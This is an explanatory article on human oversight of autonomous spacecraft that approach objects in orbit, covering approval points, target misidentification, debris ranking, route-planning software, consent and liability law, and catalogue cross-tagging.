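# Human oversight of autonomous spacecraft that identify and approach objects in orbit

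## What these spacecraft do and where people make decisions

A servicer is a spacecraft that approaches another object in orbit to inspect, repair, move or remove it. Its target is the object it is authorised to approach. Some targets are working satellites whose owners want to keep them in service longer. Others are debris, human-made objects that no longer serve a purpose, such as dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments. A rendezvous brings two spacecraft to the same place in the same orbit. Proximity operations are the controlled manoeuvres that follow once they are close.

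Spacecraft first docked in orbit in March 1966, when Neil Armstrong and David Scott joined their Gemini capsule to an uncrewed target vehicle (Reesman and Rogers, 2018, *Getting in Your Space*). Now the approaching craft often carries no crew, and the target may have stopped working years ago. Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles have docked with commercial satellites and taken over their steering. Space agencies also want to bring large debris down before it hits something. *Advancing Active Debris Removal* (Yamamoto, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Japanese space agency JAXA, cites a simulation in which removing five large, well-chosen objects a year, on top of the usual mitigation measures, was enough to stabilise the growth of debris.

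### One mission from list to departure

A mission to remove a dead satellite from low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, begins on the ground. Analysts take candidates from a catalogue, a database that links tracked orbits to named objects (the US military keeps the main public one), and many of them would take too much fuel to reach. According to *Beyond Earth* (Cannon, 2025), a guide to such missions from the Satellite Applications Catapult, a British technology centre, climbing 50 km at an altitude of about 600 km takes a change in speed of around 27 metres per second. Tilting the plane of the orbit by one degree takes 132 metres per second. ELSA-d, a demonstration servicer from the company Astroscale, had enough fuel for about 43 metres per second. A small servicer can therefore visit only objects whose orbital planes nearly match its own.

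People then choose one object, obtain its owner's consent and a licence, and check that the catalogued orbit belongs to that object and that the object is out of use. Cannon places the licence after the choice of target and before the servicer leaves its waiting orbit, though every mission he knew of had approval before launch.

The servicer then makes the slow trip to its target. An object in a lower orbit circles the Earth faster, so a servicer slightly below its target catches up without running its engine, and operators adjust its height to control how quickly. *Telescope Observation Campaign of ADRAS-J Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Lidtke, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline in which this trip took nearly seven weeks for ADRAS-J, Astroscale's 2024 mission to inspect an old Japanese rocket stage. Observations from the ground supplied the target's position until the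 spacecraft was within tens of kilometres of it. From there, a servicer has to find the target with its own cameras and other sensors, and a person or software has to recognise it, because a bright dot in roughly the right place could be a different object.

The servicer makes its final approach in short moves with waits between them. CONFERS, an industry group for satellite servicing, divides the approach into stages using spheres of 10 km, 1 km and 200 m around the target. Once close, the servicer may circle and photograph the target or, for a removal, latch on and tighten its grip until the two move as one body. It then either backs away along a path that avoids a later collision with the target, or tows the target to a lower orbit and releases it.

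Cannon puts four go/no-go decisions into this sequence: before the change of orbit, when the servicer's sensors pick up the target, before close range, and before capture. In the guide, "the servicer (or its operators)" judges whether the target is safe to approach. Most of the argument about human oversight is about whether the spacecraft or its operators should make that judgement.

### Why people cannot steer the whole way

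In low orbit, it would be hard for a pilot on the ground to fly the approach by radio, because the spacecraft is out of a ground station's view most of the time. A satellite 600 km up circles the Earth in about 97 minutes, and a single station has it above the horizon for at most 13 of them, usually fewer, and on many orbits not at all. A servicer left to drift at ten centimetres per second for the other 84 minutes would cover about 500 metres if it moved in a straight line, more than twice the radius of the innermost CONFERS sphere.

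More ground stations and relay satellites in higher orbits reduce the gaps in contact. Cannon discusses both but still calls for fallback modes that work when the link drops. In geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on Earth, a station can hold contact all day, but about a quarter of a second passes between a command and the first sign of its effect. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists on-orbit servicing among the missions that continuous human oversight alone often cannot manage. This claim is stronger for Mars than for low Earth orbit, where an operator willing to pay for enough stations and relays can close most of the gaps.

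The target matters as much as the radio link. A cargo ship bound for the International Space Station has one of the easiest targets. Station and ship exchange position, speed and health data throughout the approach, which Reesman and Rogers call a cooperative rendezvous. The station has docking ports and a robotic arm made for visiting ships. Its rules set an approach zone that extends 4 km ahead of and behind the station, and within 200 m a ship needs approval and must stay in a set corridor.

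A dead rocket stage offers none of this. It transmits no position, so the ground team had only limited observations to work from when ADRAS-J set out, Astroscale reported. It may be tumbling about an axis that nobody has measured, it has no markers to aim at, and years in orbit may have altered its surface. With this kind of target, the approaching craft "relies entirely on its own sensing", according to *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026). When a space station and a cargo ship both measure the distance between them, a difference between their measurements is a warning. A servicer next to a dead object can get that warning only from a second sensor of its own.

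### Who has to act before the next step happens

"Autonomous" has meant different things at different times. Reesman and Rogers point out that when NASA made autonomous rendezvous a requirement for the space shuttle in 1974, it meant that astronauts would carry out commands without waiting for confirmation from mission control. People were still involved, but they were aboard the shuttle rather than on the ground. It is therefore more useful to ask who must act for the next step to happen than to ask whether a spacecraft is autonomous.

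With a **human in the loop**, the spacecraft must wait for a person to approve a given step before taking it. With a **human on the loop**, the spacecraft takes the step unless a person who is watching stops it. Under **full autonomy**, the spacecraft takes the step and no person is in a position to intervene.

The practical difference is thus what happens when the servicer is out of contact, as it often is in low orbit. An operator who is nominally on the loop cannot stop anything during those minutes, so the servicer is fully autonomous. With an operator in the loop, losing contact only delays the operation, provided that the servicer is somewhere it can safely wait.

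These labels apply to single steps of a mission and rarely to a whole spacecraft. For example, DARPA, the US defence research agency, flew a pair of satellites called Orbital Express in 2007. The mission's planners wrote "authority to proceed" points into each sequence of events, where the spacecraft would stop for approval from the ground, and classed each point as minor or major. Controllers then chose whether to enforce all of the points, only the major ones, or none. The combinations gave seven levels of autonomy. At level 0 people had to approve every action, while at level 6 the spacecraft ran several sequences without stopping, potentially with no ground contact.

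A servicer may also be allowed to back away by itself even if it needs a person's approval for every move forward. This makes sense because moving forward unnecessarily can destroy both spacecraft, while a needless retreat usually just uses fuel and time.

### Four mistakes called misidentification

A person who approves an approach vouches for several facts, any of which can be wrong. People tend to call all the resulting mistakes "misidentification". A firm that tows abandoned vehicles can make all the same mistakes.

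*Wrong type* means mistaking one kind of object for another. The towing crew, sent to clear scrap metal, takes a motorcycle that was standing under a tarpaulin. In orbit, an analyst mistakes a satellite for a debris fragment. This mistake is easier to make than it sounds, because the telescopes that track such objects often record only an unresolved point of light, and analysts then have to infer size and shape.

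*Wrong identity* means taking one object for another, as when the crew tows a grey hatchback identical to the one on the order. Trackers can also confuse two objects by assigning measurements of one to the other, which they call cross-tagging. ADRAS-J and its target were cross-tagged in the public catalogue in May 2024, and Lidtke and colleagues attribute part of an apparent jump in the distance between them to this error. Astroscale also had satellite-navigation fixes from ADRAS-J, which outsiders following the encounter through the catalogue lacked.

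*Wrong status* means mistaking a working satellite for a dead one. A satellite that appears not to manoeuvre or transmit may be dead, but it may also be a spare in storage, or be transmitting at times and on frequencies that nobody has been checking.

*Wrong permission* differs from the others because the identification is correct. The towing firm has found the car on the order, and its owner really has abandoned it, but the car stands on private land where the firm has no right to tow. In orbit, the servicer heads for the object its operator intended, but the operator has no right to approach it. Yamamoto and colleagues treat the owner's permission as a condition for touching another country's object, and Cannon warns that others may take a unilateral approach for a hostile act. The risk is greatest with a sensitive satellite, one whose owner would treat an uninvited approach as a security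 threat whether or not the satellite still works.

Each mistake takes different evidence to detect. A sharp picture from a hundred metres can show that an object is the wrong type, and often that it is the wrong object if there are photographs from before launch to compare it with. The picture is much weaker evidence of status, since a satellite with every panel intact may be dead or merely idle. Permission is recorded in letters and licences on the ground, so better onboard cameras cannot help to confirm it. One mistake can also cause another. Consent applies to a named object, so an operator who has the wrong object also lacks permission, even though the paperwork looks in order.

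### False positives, false negatives and base rates

The person or system checking a target can make two kinds of error. A false positive, as used here, means accepting an object as a permitted target when the servicer should not approach it. A false negative means rejecting a permitted target. "Positive" therefore means approval to proceed, unlike in medicine, where a positive test is usually bad news.

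A false positive is worse than a false negative because it can damage a working satellite or start a dispute between governments, while a false negative leaves a piece of debris where it was or wastes a journey. Stricter checks generally reduce false positives but increase false negatives. For most missions that tradeoff is worthwhile, unless the checks are so strict that the servicer never approaches anything.

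How much people can trust a "yes" from sorting software also depends on the base rate, the share of a given kind of object in the population being sorted. When software that sorts dead satellites from working ones is run on objects that are nearly all dead, its "dead" labels will mostly be right, but if the same software is run on an orbit full of working satellites, many of the objects it labels "dead" can be working. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a mission planner who does not know what mix of objects it came from.

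### What spacecraft do by themselves today

People on the ground still draw up the list of objects, choose one, obtain consent, settle its identity and status, and plan the long transfer. They usually also give approval at the major decision points. Spacecraft do more of the work as they get closer to the target. They measure range and direction, fire thrusters to hold a position or circle the target, and break off if they detect a problem. ADRAS-J broke off by itself on a first circuit of its target, a rocket stage, in June 2024, according to SatNews (2024), and again after reaching 15 metres, according to Ex Terra JSC's *ADRAS-J Achieves 15-Meter Approach to Space Debris*. Some tasks can be done in either place. For example, Lidtke and colleagues note that the target's orbit could be worked out on board or from sensor data sent to the ground.

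Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much people supervise rendezvous. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models* describes rendezvous as changing from a rare, human-supervised procedure to a routine part of space operations. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* calls current close-range practice "heavily human-in-the-loop and teleoperated" and gives cargo deliveries to the space station as its example. Both can be true, because an operation can become frequent long before people stop supervising it. For work close to anything valuable, the second description fits better.

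Limited capability is only part of the reason people stay involved; autonomous navigation has also failed in orbit. Orbital Express flew itself from 200 km away to a docking in 2007. But during one of its planned manoeuvres a sensor computer failed, the navigation system began rejecting new measurements, and errors in the old ones compounded until the satellites' relative position was poorly known. Ground controllers worked around the fault and prevented a collision. Two years earlier, NASA's DART spacecraft had tried to manoeuvre around a communications satellite with little or no human involvement. Bad navigation data made it burn too much propellant, and 11 hours into a 24-hour mission it started to retire itself and ran into the satellite.

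Newer evidence is arriving slowly. NASA planned its SSPICY mission as a series of inspections with minimal input from controllers, but Wall (2026) reported in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* that the mission lost its spacecraft during commissioning. Another Starfish Space craft, Otter Pup 2, had come within 25 metres of a private satellite by late October 2026 but had not yet attempted what would be the first docking of two private satellites in low orbit.

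## Choosing an object and obtaining permission to approach it

Low Earth orbit holds more large debris than anyone can afford to remove. *Identifying the 50 statistically-most-concerning derelict objects in LEO* (McKnight, Witner and colleagues, 2021) counts nearly 1,300 massive dead objects there, weighing more than two million kilograms in total. Removing one costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Universe Today's *These are the Most Concerning Pieces of Space Debris* (2025). Someone has to decide which objects are worth a mission and then ask their owners for permission.

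### How analysts rank debris

Most rankings start by multiplying the probability that an object will be in a collision by the amount of debris the collision would create. Analysts can't count the fragments in advance, so they often use the object's mass instead. A 9,000 kg rocket stage with a one in a thousand chance of a collision scores 9 kg, the average mass that would break up if the same situation were repeated many times.

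Analysts can then adjust the score. An object that will stay in orbit for centuries has more time to hit something than one that atmospheric drag will bring down in twenty years. A target in an awkward orbit takes more fuel to reach. Rocket stages are usually easier to grip than satellites because they have an engine nozzle to hold.

Eleven teams from space agencies, universities and companies each submitted a list of 50 objects for the 2021 paper, and they differed widely in how much they counted mass. In the index from Alessandro Rossi, of Italy's national research council, doubling an object's mass doubles its score, other things being equal. Luciano Anselmo and Carmen Pardini, of the same council, raise mass to the power 1.75, so doubling it multiplies the score by about 3.4. Darren McKnight's formula counts mass once as a measure of the object's size and again as a measure of the debris,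 so doubling it quadruples the score.

The teams also treated near misses differently. Rachel Witner's method divides the score of a close approach by ten for every kilometre between the objects, so a pass at 3 km counts for a hundredth of a pass at 1 km. Below 1 km, the method gives all passes the same score, because the public orbit data are too uncertain to separate a miss of 50 metres from one of 500. Only one team, the Russians Andrey Baranov and Dmitriy Grishko, concentrated on how efficiently a mission could remove the objects.

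Combining the lists required another choice. The paper gave each object points for its positions and multiplied them by the number of lists it appeared on. *Most-concerning derelict objects in LEO*, a later paper that applied voting theory to the same lists, showed that other reasonable rules can give different answers. Universe Today reports that three rules each ranked a different object first, those with catalogue numbers 22566, 22220 and 27006. The teams had named 273 objects in total, and only one was on every list.

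McKnight, Cassady and colleagues (2025) presented *Top 50 List for 2025*, an updated list of debris that should be removed from orbit, at a congress in Sydney in October 2025. New Space Economy's *The Top 50 Space Debris Items That Should Be Removed* (2025) describes the method. The team added up the risk from more than three years of recorded close approaches with a collision probability above one in a million. It kept objects above 700 km that weighed at least 600 kg and had enough close approaches to judge. It raised the scores of objects in crowded altitude bands, where collisions are more likely in the long run. It then simulated removing the objects one by one, because removing one also lowers the risk to the objects that passed near it.

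The heise online article *Experts identify the 50 most dangerous pieces of space debris* lists 50 objects, 44 of which are rocket stages. A 9,000 kg Russian stage launched in 2004 ranks first, and Envisat, a European satellite of about eight tonnes that failed in 2012, ranks second. According to the article, removing all 50 would halve the risk of new debris, and removing the first ten would cut it by about a third.

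None of the three objects that topped the older lists is near the top now. In New Space Economy's copy, object 22220 is 26th, object 22566 is 29th and object 27006 is missing. New data and the new method both contributed to the change. A planner can therefore use such a list to find good candidates, but the difference between fifth and fifteenth place means little.

### A worked ranking

Suppose a mission can remove one of three objects. Fuel use follows Cannon's figures from the previous section, which are 27 metres per second for a 50 km change in height and 132 for a one-degree change in tilt. The other numbers are invented. Reaching stage A requires changing tilt by three degrees and height by 100 km. Satellite B requires one degree and 50 km, and stage C requires half a degree and 100 km.

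| | Stage A | Satellite B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 9,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,400 kg |
| Chance of a collision per year | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Chance × mass | 0.9 kg | 0.6 kg | 0.28 kg |
| Years left in orbit (counting at most 100) | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Risk over those years | 90 kg | 18 kg | 28 kg |
| Chance that capture works | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Average risk removed per attempt | 72 kg | 9 kg | 22.4 kg |
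| Change in speed needed | 450 m/s | 159 m/s | 120 m/s |
| Risk removed per 100 m/s | 16 kg | 5.7 kg | 18.7 kg |

Ranking the objects by probability and mass alone gives the order A, B, C. Counting the years left in orbit moves C ahead of B, and also counting capture and fuel moves C ahead of A. However, dividing by fuel makes sense only if fuel limits the mission. A servicer that has enough fuel for one long trip should go to A, because removing A eliminates more than three times as much risk as removing C.

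None of these rows covers permission. If only B's owner agrees, B is the target, although it came last in the final ranking.

### When software chooses the order

A servicer that visits several objects also needs a route, and it is reasonable to have software plan it. Ten objects can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders, and the best order changes if fuel runs low or a trip takes longer than planned.

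*Evaluating Robustness and Adaptability in Learning-Based Mission Planning for Active Debris Removal* (Bandyopadhyay and Waxenegger-Wilfing, 2026) compared three planners in simulation. Each run placed 50 pieces of debris at altitudes between 700 and 800 km, in orbits with slightly different tilts. The servicer started at a refuelling station and had seven days to reach as many objects as it could. A full tank allowed a total velocity change of 3 km/s. The servicer could return to the station to refuel, but the trip used time and fuel.

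Two of the planners were neural networks trained by trial and error. They earned one point for each object reached and lost half a point for each refuelling trip. One network trained only on the standard mission, while the other trained for more than five times as many steps on missions with varying amounts of fuel and time. The third planner was a tree search, which needs no training. Before each move, it simulated 200 possible continuations and used the results to choose the move.

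The researchers then tested all three on the standard mission, on a three-day mission, and on a seven-day mission with a third of the fuel capacity. The table gives the average number of objects reached over 100 runs.

| Planner | Standard mission | Three days | Less fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on one mission | 29.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| Network trained on varied missions | 28.2 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
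| Tree search | 27.1 | 11.9 | 15.0 |

The network trained on one mission was best at that mission but did badly when fuel was short, often running out early. Varied training helped, but with less fuel the number of objects reached still ranged from 4 to 15 across runs. The tree search always reached between 14 and 16 objects.

Bandyopadhyay and Waxenegger-Wilfing conclude that tree search performs best when constraints change. Their results support this for changes in fuel but not in time, since tree search came last on the three-day mission. They also consider its slowness a drawback, as it took more than four minutes per simulated mission on a laptop, while the networks took under a second. Speed matters less on a real mission, because choosing the next target is seldom urgent and a ground team could run the search while the servicer waits in a safe orbit.

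The simulation is also far from current practice. Reaching 29 objects in a week means about six hours per object, whereas ADRAS-J needed nearly seven weeks to reach one. The model omits orbital disturbances and counts an object as done once the servicer arrives, with no inspection or capture. Every object is worth one point, so a nine-tonne rocket stage scores no more than a small satellite in an orbit that is easier to reach.

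More important for oversight, the test was set up so that all 50 candidates were debris. The planner never had to determine whether an object was working, who owned it or whether the owner had agreed to the approach. A licensing authority could therefore use a high score in this test as evidence about route planning, but not about whether the software can choose what to approach.

At each step in the study, a filter prevents the planner from selecting objects it has already visited or moves that the remaining fuel or time rules out. An operator could extend this filter to block every object without a valid approval. The planner would still be free to choose the order in which it visits the approved objects.

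With a fixed list of this kind, a bad decision by the software usually wastes fuel or time, because people have already checked every object on the list. If the software may add objects, it would need to determine each one's type, identity, status and permission correctly by itself, and a mistake can send the servicer to a working satellite or to one whose owner never agreed to the approach.

A fixed list still needs updating. An owner may consent only for certain months, a dormant satellite may start transmitting again, and a changed route may pass close to somebody else's spacecraft. Each approval should therefore have an expiry date and conditions that the software can check. It makes sense to let software remove objects from the list without human approval and suggest new ones, as long as a person must approve each addition.

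*AI-Driven Multi-Criteria Decision System for Sustainable Orbital Debris Mitigation* (Fassel, 2026) proposes a system that ranks objects by both technical and legal criteria. Such a system must treat the owner's consent as a requirement rather than as one score among several, because otherwise a high enough danger score could outweigh the owner's refusal.

### Who can give permission

A company in the United States, Europe or Japan would need permission from a foreign and possibly unfriendly government to approach most of the 50 objects on the 2025 list, because 34 are Russian or Soviet and ten are Chinese. The other six are American, European or Japanese. They make up about 16% of the list's total risk score, based on New Space Economy's copy, in which some scores are estimates. Most of that share comes from Envisat and a Japanese H-2 rocket stage, which rank second and third.

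The need for consent comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space, and being in space does not change who owns it. The article makes no exception for objects that have stopped working. Kyriakopoulos, Pazartzis and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Space Situational Awareness* that the treaties do not define debris. Lawyers generally treat it as a kind of non-functional space object, to which the same law applies. So a satellite that failed thirty years ago still has an owner, and a servicer cannot claim it as abandoned property.

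When a government owns a satellite that it registered and launched from its own territory, that government alone can take responsibility for it. Commercial satellites can involve several countries. Suppose a company in country A orders a satellite, country A registers it, and a rocket launches it from country B. If the company later sells the satellite to a buyer in country C, the buyer owns it, but country A still has jurisdiction and control.

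A and B are also both launching states. The Liability Convention of 1972 defines a launching state as one that launches an object, pays for or arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A state remains a launching state after the satellite is sold. Country C does not become one merely because its company bought the satellite. Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can register an object, so the sale alone cannot move the registration to C.

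No treaty sets out whom a servicer must ask for permission in such a case. The safest reading is that the servicer needs agreement from both the owner, because the satellite is its property, and the registering state, because that state has jurisdiction. The launching states should at least know about the plan, since they may have to pay for any damage. Even the owner may be hard to identify. When a launch failure stranded the communications satellite AsiaSat 3 in 1997, the insurers took ownership of it after paying the claim.

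Kyriakopoulos and colleagues note that not every state registers its objects, and that the information states must provide is not detailed enough to locate an object later. Even with a registered name and a willing owner, an operator may still have to show that the object it has detected is the registered one. The next section covers this problem.

McKnight and colleagues also point out that the public catalogue leaves out some sensitive military and intelligence satellites, so no ranking built on it can include them. An object that matches nothing in the catalogue may belong to an owner who would strongly object to a spacecraft approaching it.

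### Liability for approaching the wrong satellite

If a space object causes damage on the ground, its launching state must pay whether or not anyone was careless. For damage in orbit, Article III of the Liability Convention requires a state to pay only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues regard proving fault as a problem in itself, because the Convention does not define it. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one, and neither country brought a claim under the Convention.

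If a servicer licensed to approach a dead satellite instead went to another country's working satellite and broke a solar panel, fault should be easier to argue than in a collision with drifting debris. Somebody chose the target and sent the commands, and the servicer's records should contain both. The claimant's government would ask what checks the operator made, whether they met its licence and normal industry practice, and who approved the approach. That government would have to make the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If the governments could not agree, they could set up a commission, but its decision would bind them only if both had accepted that beforehand.

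An operator that relied on bad data might still be held responsible. According to Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, many agreements for sharing tracking data state that the provider is not liable for inaccuracies, so an operator that relied on a single wrong catalogue entry might be unable to recover the cost from anyone else. A court or commission could also ask why the operator had not checked the entry against a second source.

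Software makes it harder to establish who was at fault. The Convention refers to the fault of a state and of persons, so a claimant would have to trace the planning software's mistake to the people who designed it, tested it or allowed it to act alone. A fixed list comes with a record of who approved each object, but if the software added the object itself, the main question becomes whether it was careless to let it do so.

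If the servicer only comes close and takes photographs, the satellite's owner probably can't claim compensation under the Liability Convention, because it defines damage as injury, loss of life, or loss of or damage to property. An owner that used fuel to move away would struggle to recover money without physical damage. Its government may still be furious, and for a sensitive satellite, the serious consequences of a mistaken approach are likely to be political.

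Unlike inspection, bringing a large satellite down may drop surviving pieces on the ground, where the satellite's original launching states are liable for damage regardless of fault. A launching state that would owe nothing for a blameless collision in orbit could therefore have to pay for damage caused by a removal that someone else carried out, so it has good reason to ask for an indemnity before it agrees.

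### Law, draft law and voluntary standards

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its private operators and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The United States, the EU, Japan and the UK do this differently. The American and European drafts described here may have changed during 2026, so applicants should check the current versions before applying.

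In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses an operator's radio links and requires it to disclose planned proximity operations. The Commerce Department licenses private imaging from orbit, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviews payloads before launch. Together, these powers did not provide for a general licence for activity in orbit, so some servicing work had no obvious regulator.

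In the UK, an operator needs a licence from the Civil Aviation Authority. The Space Industry Act 2018 covers activity from the UK, and the Outer Space Act 1986 covers UK operators acting abroad. Neither Act was written for in-orbit servicing, so the regulator handles close approaches by reviewing the mission and setting licence conditions.

Japan has the most specific rules of the four. Its Space Activities Act of 2016 requires a licence to control a spacecraft, and in 2021 the government published guidelines on applying this requirement to servicers. Under the guidelines, an applicant should show that the target's owner has agreed, plan a safe approach and make information about the mission available. An applicant who ignores the guidelines will probably have trouble obtaining the licence, even though they are not a statute.

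In the EU, member states license servicers under their own laws. France, for example, added requirements for servicing to its technical regulations in 2024. Servicers licensed in different member states may therefore have met different conditions.

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules, including some for servicing missions, but its proposed start date was 2030, so it did not bind missions flying in 2026. In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed dedicated rules for servicing spacecraft. In August 2025, the US president ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise missions that existing rules did not clearly cover.

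**Voluntary standards.** In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 24330, a standard for proximity operations and servicing. The industry group CONFERS also calls for consent and openness in its principles. Neither document binds an operator by itself, but a regulator can write them into a licence, and after an accident they would be an obvious way to judge whether the operator had taken reasonable care.

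Under any of these systems, the servicer's government can license its own company to fly, but it cannot consent to the approach on behalf of a foreign owner.

### SSPICY chose targets that reduced the problem

The simplest way for an operator to avoid much of the difficulty of obtaining permission is to bring a target into orbit. Starfish Space's prototype Otter Pup 2 has practised on a satellite set aside for the purpose, according to Mediasat's *Starfish Space readies its first Otter spacecraft for in-orbit satellite servicing* (2026). Using such a target settles consent before launch, but it is poor practice for finding an old object in an unknown condition.

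SSPICY, a more ambitious NASA inspection mission that Starfish Space operated, was to visit up to four dead American objects over two years, coming within hundreds of metres without touching them. NASA's selection criteria were medium size, US origin, a circular orbit at least 400 km up, and a position near the orbit where the rocket would release the servicer. These criteria save fuel and simplify the approach but do not select for danger, though only three American objects, all Iridium communications satellites, are on the 2025 list.

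Because the targets were restricted to American objects, the operator could usually ask an American owner for permission, with the US government as the registering state. The restriction also kept most possible disputes out of international law. The Liability Convention does not cover damage that a launching state's object causes to that state's own nationals, so an American owner with a complaint would go to an American court.

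However, the published descriptions of the restriction cover different groups of satellites. NASA's *Getting SSPICY* referred to satellites that were "U.S. owned", NASA's later criteria specified "U.S.-origin" objects, and Mediasat wrote of "US-built" ones. A foreign company may own a satellite built in the US, and that company's government may have registered it. The operator can determine whom to ask for permission only from the satellite's ownership and registration.

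SpaceNews reported that, besides considering nationality, Starfish Space would have its servicer approach only objects whose owners had given permission, and that the company had an undisclosed list of candidates. Mediasat reported that the company would make its final choice from a shortlist after launch. This is similar to the fixed list described above, since people decide which objects the servicer may visit, but the choice among them and the order of visits can wait until the servicer's orbit and condition are known.

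The arrangement never had its test, because Starfish Space lost the spacecraft during commissioning.

### Removal craft can also interfere with working satellites

Kyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that debris-removal systems could collect working satellites "with the same ease of execution" and could therefore serve as weapons. That overstates the case for some designs, since a working satellite may manoeuvre away and a magnetic gripper needs a matching plate on its target. The concern applies most strongly to spacecraft built to capture objects that cannot cooperate, because they do not need the target's help. These spacecraft would also be the most useful for removing old debris.

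Even inspection can cause suspicion, because detailed photographs of a satellite may reveal what it does, and a servicer that can hold position near debris can also follow a military satellite. The customer may add to the suspicion. Mediasat reported that Starfish Space's first Otter would send its data to both NASA and the US military, and that the company also works on military programmes. A foreign government that believes a mission is inspecting debris may still object because the mission gives the operator practice at approaching satellites.

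Operators can reassure others by announcing the target and dates, publishing the servicer's planned path, giving nearby operators a contact who will answer at any hour, and releasing pictures afterwards. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already calls for states to consult others before activities that could cause harmful interference. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues cite a more demanding proposal, under which countries would design and operate removal systems together so that nobody would regard them as weapons.

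These measures help outsiders judge whether a servicer is doing what its operator said it would, but the servicer could still do something else. Outsiders also need to be able to observe it themselves, as Lidtke and colleagues did when they followed ADRAS-J with telescopes.

An operator can seek an owner's consent without telling other countries which object it plans to approach. For the SSPICY mission, Starfish Space planned to ask every owner for permission but kept its list of candidate objects private. That may have been enough for the owners, but another country watching the Otter spacecraft change orbit would have had little way to tell which object it was heading for or whether the owner had agreed. If an owner wants confidentiality, the operator can at least give the target and dates to governments with satellites nearby.

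## Checking the object's identity and whether it still works

An owner gives consent for a named satellite or rocket stage, but the servicer uses an orbit to find it. A catalogue lists which object is in which orbit, and every match was originally a person's judgement. Before departure, an operator has to confirm that the object in that orbit is the one named in the consent and, separately, that it is out of use.

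### How an orbit gets a name

A radar or telescope records where an object was at a given moment. T.S. Kelso, who runs CelesTrak, a public source of orbital data, points out in *Challenges Identifying Newly Launched Objects* (2017) that nothing in this record positively identifies the object. To identify it, trackers join measurements from different passes into one orbit, match the orbit to a launch, and decide which object from that launch it is.

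*Analyst Objects*, a page that accompanies the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, lists the traditional US criteria for cataloguing newly found debris. The object must have stayed up for more than one orbit, and trackers must have followed it long enough to know its orbit well and traced it to a specific launch. Until then it is an "analyst object" with a provisional number. The US military reported about 17,600 of these in February 2022, but outsiders could reliably follow fewer than 700 of them in the published data.

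Trackers can match an object to a launch by watching how the plane of its orbit turns. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns this plane. Objects from one launch start in the same plane and turn at nearly the same rate, so a plot of their planes over weeks or months gives nearly parallel lines. A former orbital analyst describes this test in The Space Review's *Assigning an identification to a satellite, revisited*. He applied it to 11 objects from a launch in April 2024, and all 11 fell on a single line. He had earlier thought one of them was light debris, but the US military later catalogued it as a satellite, Korsat-1. The test can therefore link an object to the right launch without establishing what the object is.

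McDowell writes in *Object Catalogs* that a catalogue number really belongs to a tracked orbit, and that its association with a physical object "is an inference". He sometimes disagrees with the US military's inference and records his own. The military also fairly often swaps the numbers of two objects or gives a number to a different object. Orbits recorded before the change stay under the old number, so a planner who downloads the history of one number may get parts of the histories of two objects.

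Some objects' identities can't be recovered. If a rocket releases three cubesats (small satellites built to a standard size) that look alike, and all three fail at once, trackers have three orbits and three names, and even the owners can't match them. The US catalogue leaves such objects with labels like "OBJECT C". McDowell assigns the names arbitrarily and marks them as uncertain, which keeps his national totals correct. A planner who copies a name without the mark wouldn't know it was a guess.

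The large rocket stages near the top of the removal lists are usually easier to identify. A nine-tonne stage that trackers have followed for twenty years, with nothing similar nearby, is hard to confuse with anything else. The risk of misidentification is greatest where similar objects travel together.

Looking the object up in a second catalogue may add little. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Satellite Catalog (TraCSS Cat) Specification* (2026), the US government's civil catalogue takes each satellite's name and number from the Defense Department. McDowell's main list uses the same numbers. If all three give the same name, it may come from one original decision.

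### How two objects exchange identities

Cross-tagging can happen whenever two satellites pass close together. Call them A and B:

1. The catalogue has an orbit for each satellite, and software uses it to predict where each will be.
2. A telescope records two points of light close together. Software assigns each point to the nearest prediction, and if the predictions are wrong by more than the gap between the satellites, it can assign B's point to A.
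3. Software recalculates A's orbit with a position that belonged to B. The result may fit neither satellite.
4. The next prediction for A starts from this bad orbit, so another wrong assignment becomes more likely.
5. The satellites move apart. Either new measurements pull both orbits back to normal, or each number stays with the wrong satellite until somebody notices.

Researchers had a good chance to measure the problem when the communications satellite Galaxy 15 developed a fault. From April 2010 it ignored commands and drifted east through the crowded geostationary belt, passing other satellites. It couldn't manoeuvre, so any sudden change in its catalogued orbit had to come from the tracking. Its operator also knew exactly where it was, because it carried a navigation transponder. Oltrogge and Alfano, in *Determination of Orbit Cross-Tag Events and Maneuvers with Orbit Detective*, examined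 348 orbits published during the drift and found that 52 of them, or 15%, contained cross-tags or similar inconsistencies. The dates of these suspect orbits closely matched those of its passes near other satellites.

The method compares each published orbit with the ones before and after it. A cross-tag usually appears as a spike, where the orbit jumps and soon returns to its old value, while a manoeuvre appears as a step, where the satellite stays in its new orbit. A lasting exchange of identities would also look like a step, so an analyst who finds a step should check whether a neighbour's orbit stepped the opposite way at the same time.

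More frequent tracking did not prevent cross-tagging elsewhere in the geostationary belt. Oltrogge and Alfano suggest measuring two satellites when they are furthest apart in the sky, though they doubt that a network of shared sensors could always do this. A servicing mission has the same difficulty because it deliberately brings two objects close together, which is how ADRAS-J and its target came to be cross-tagged.

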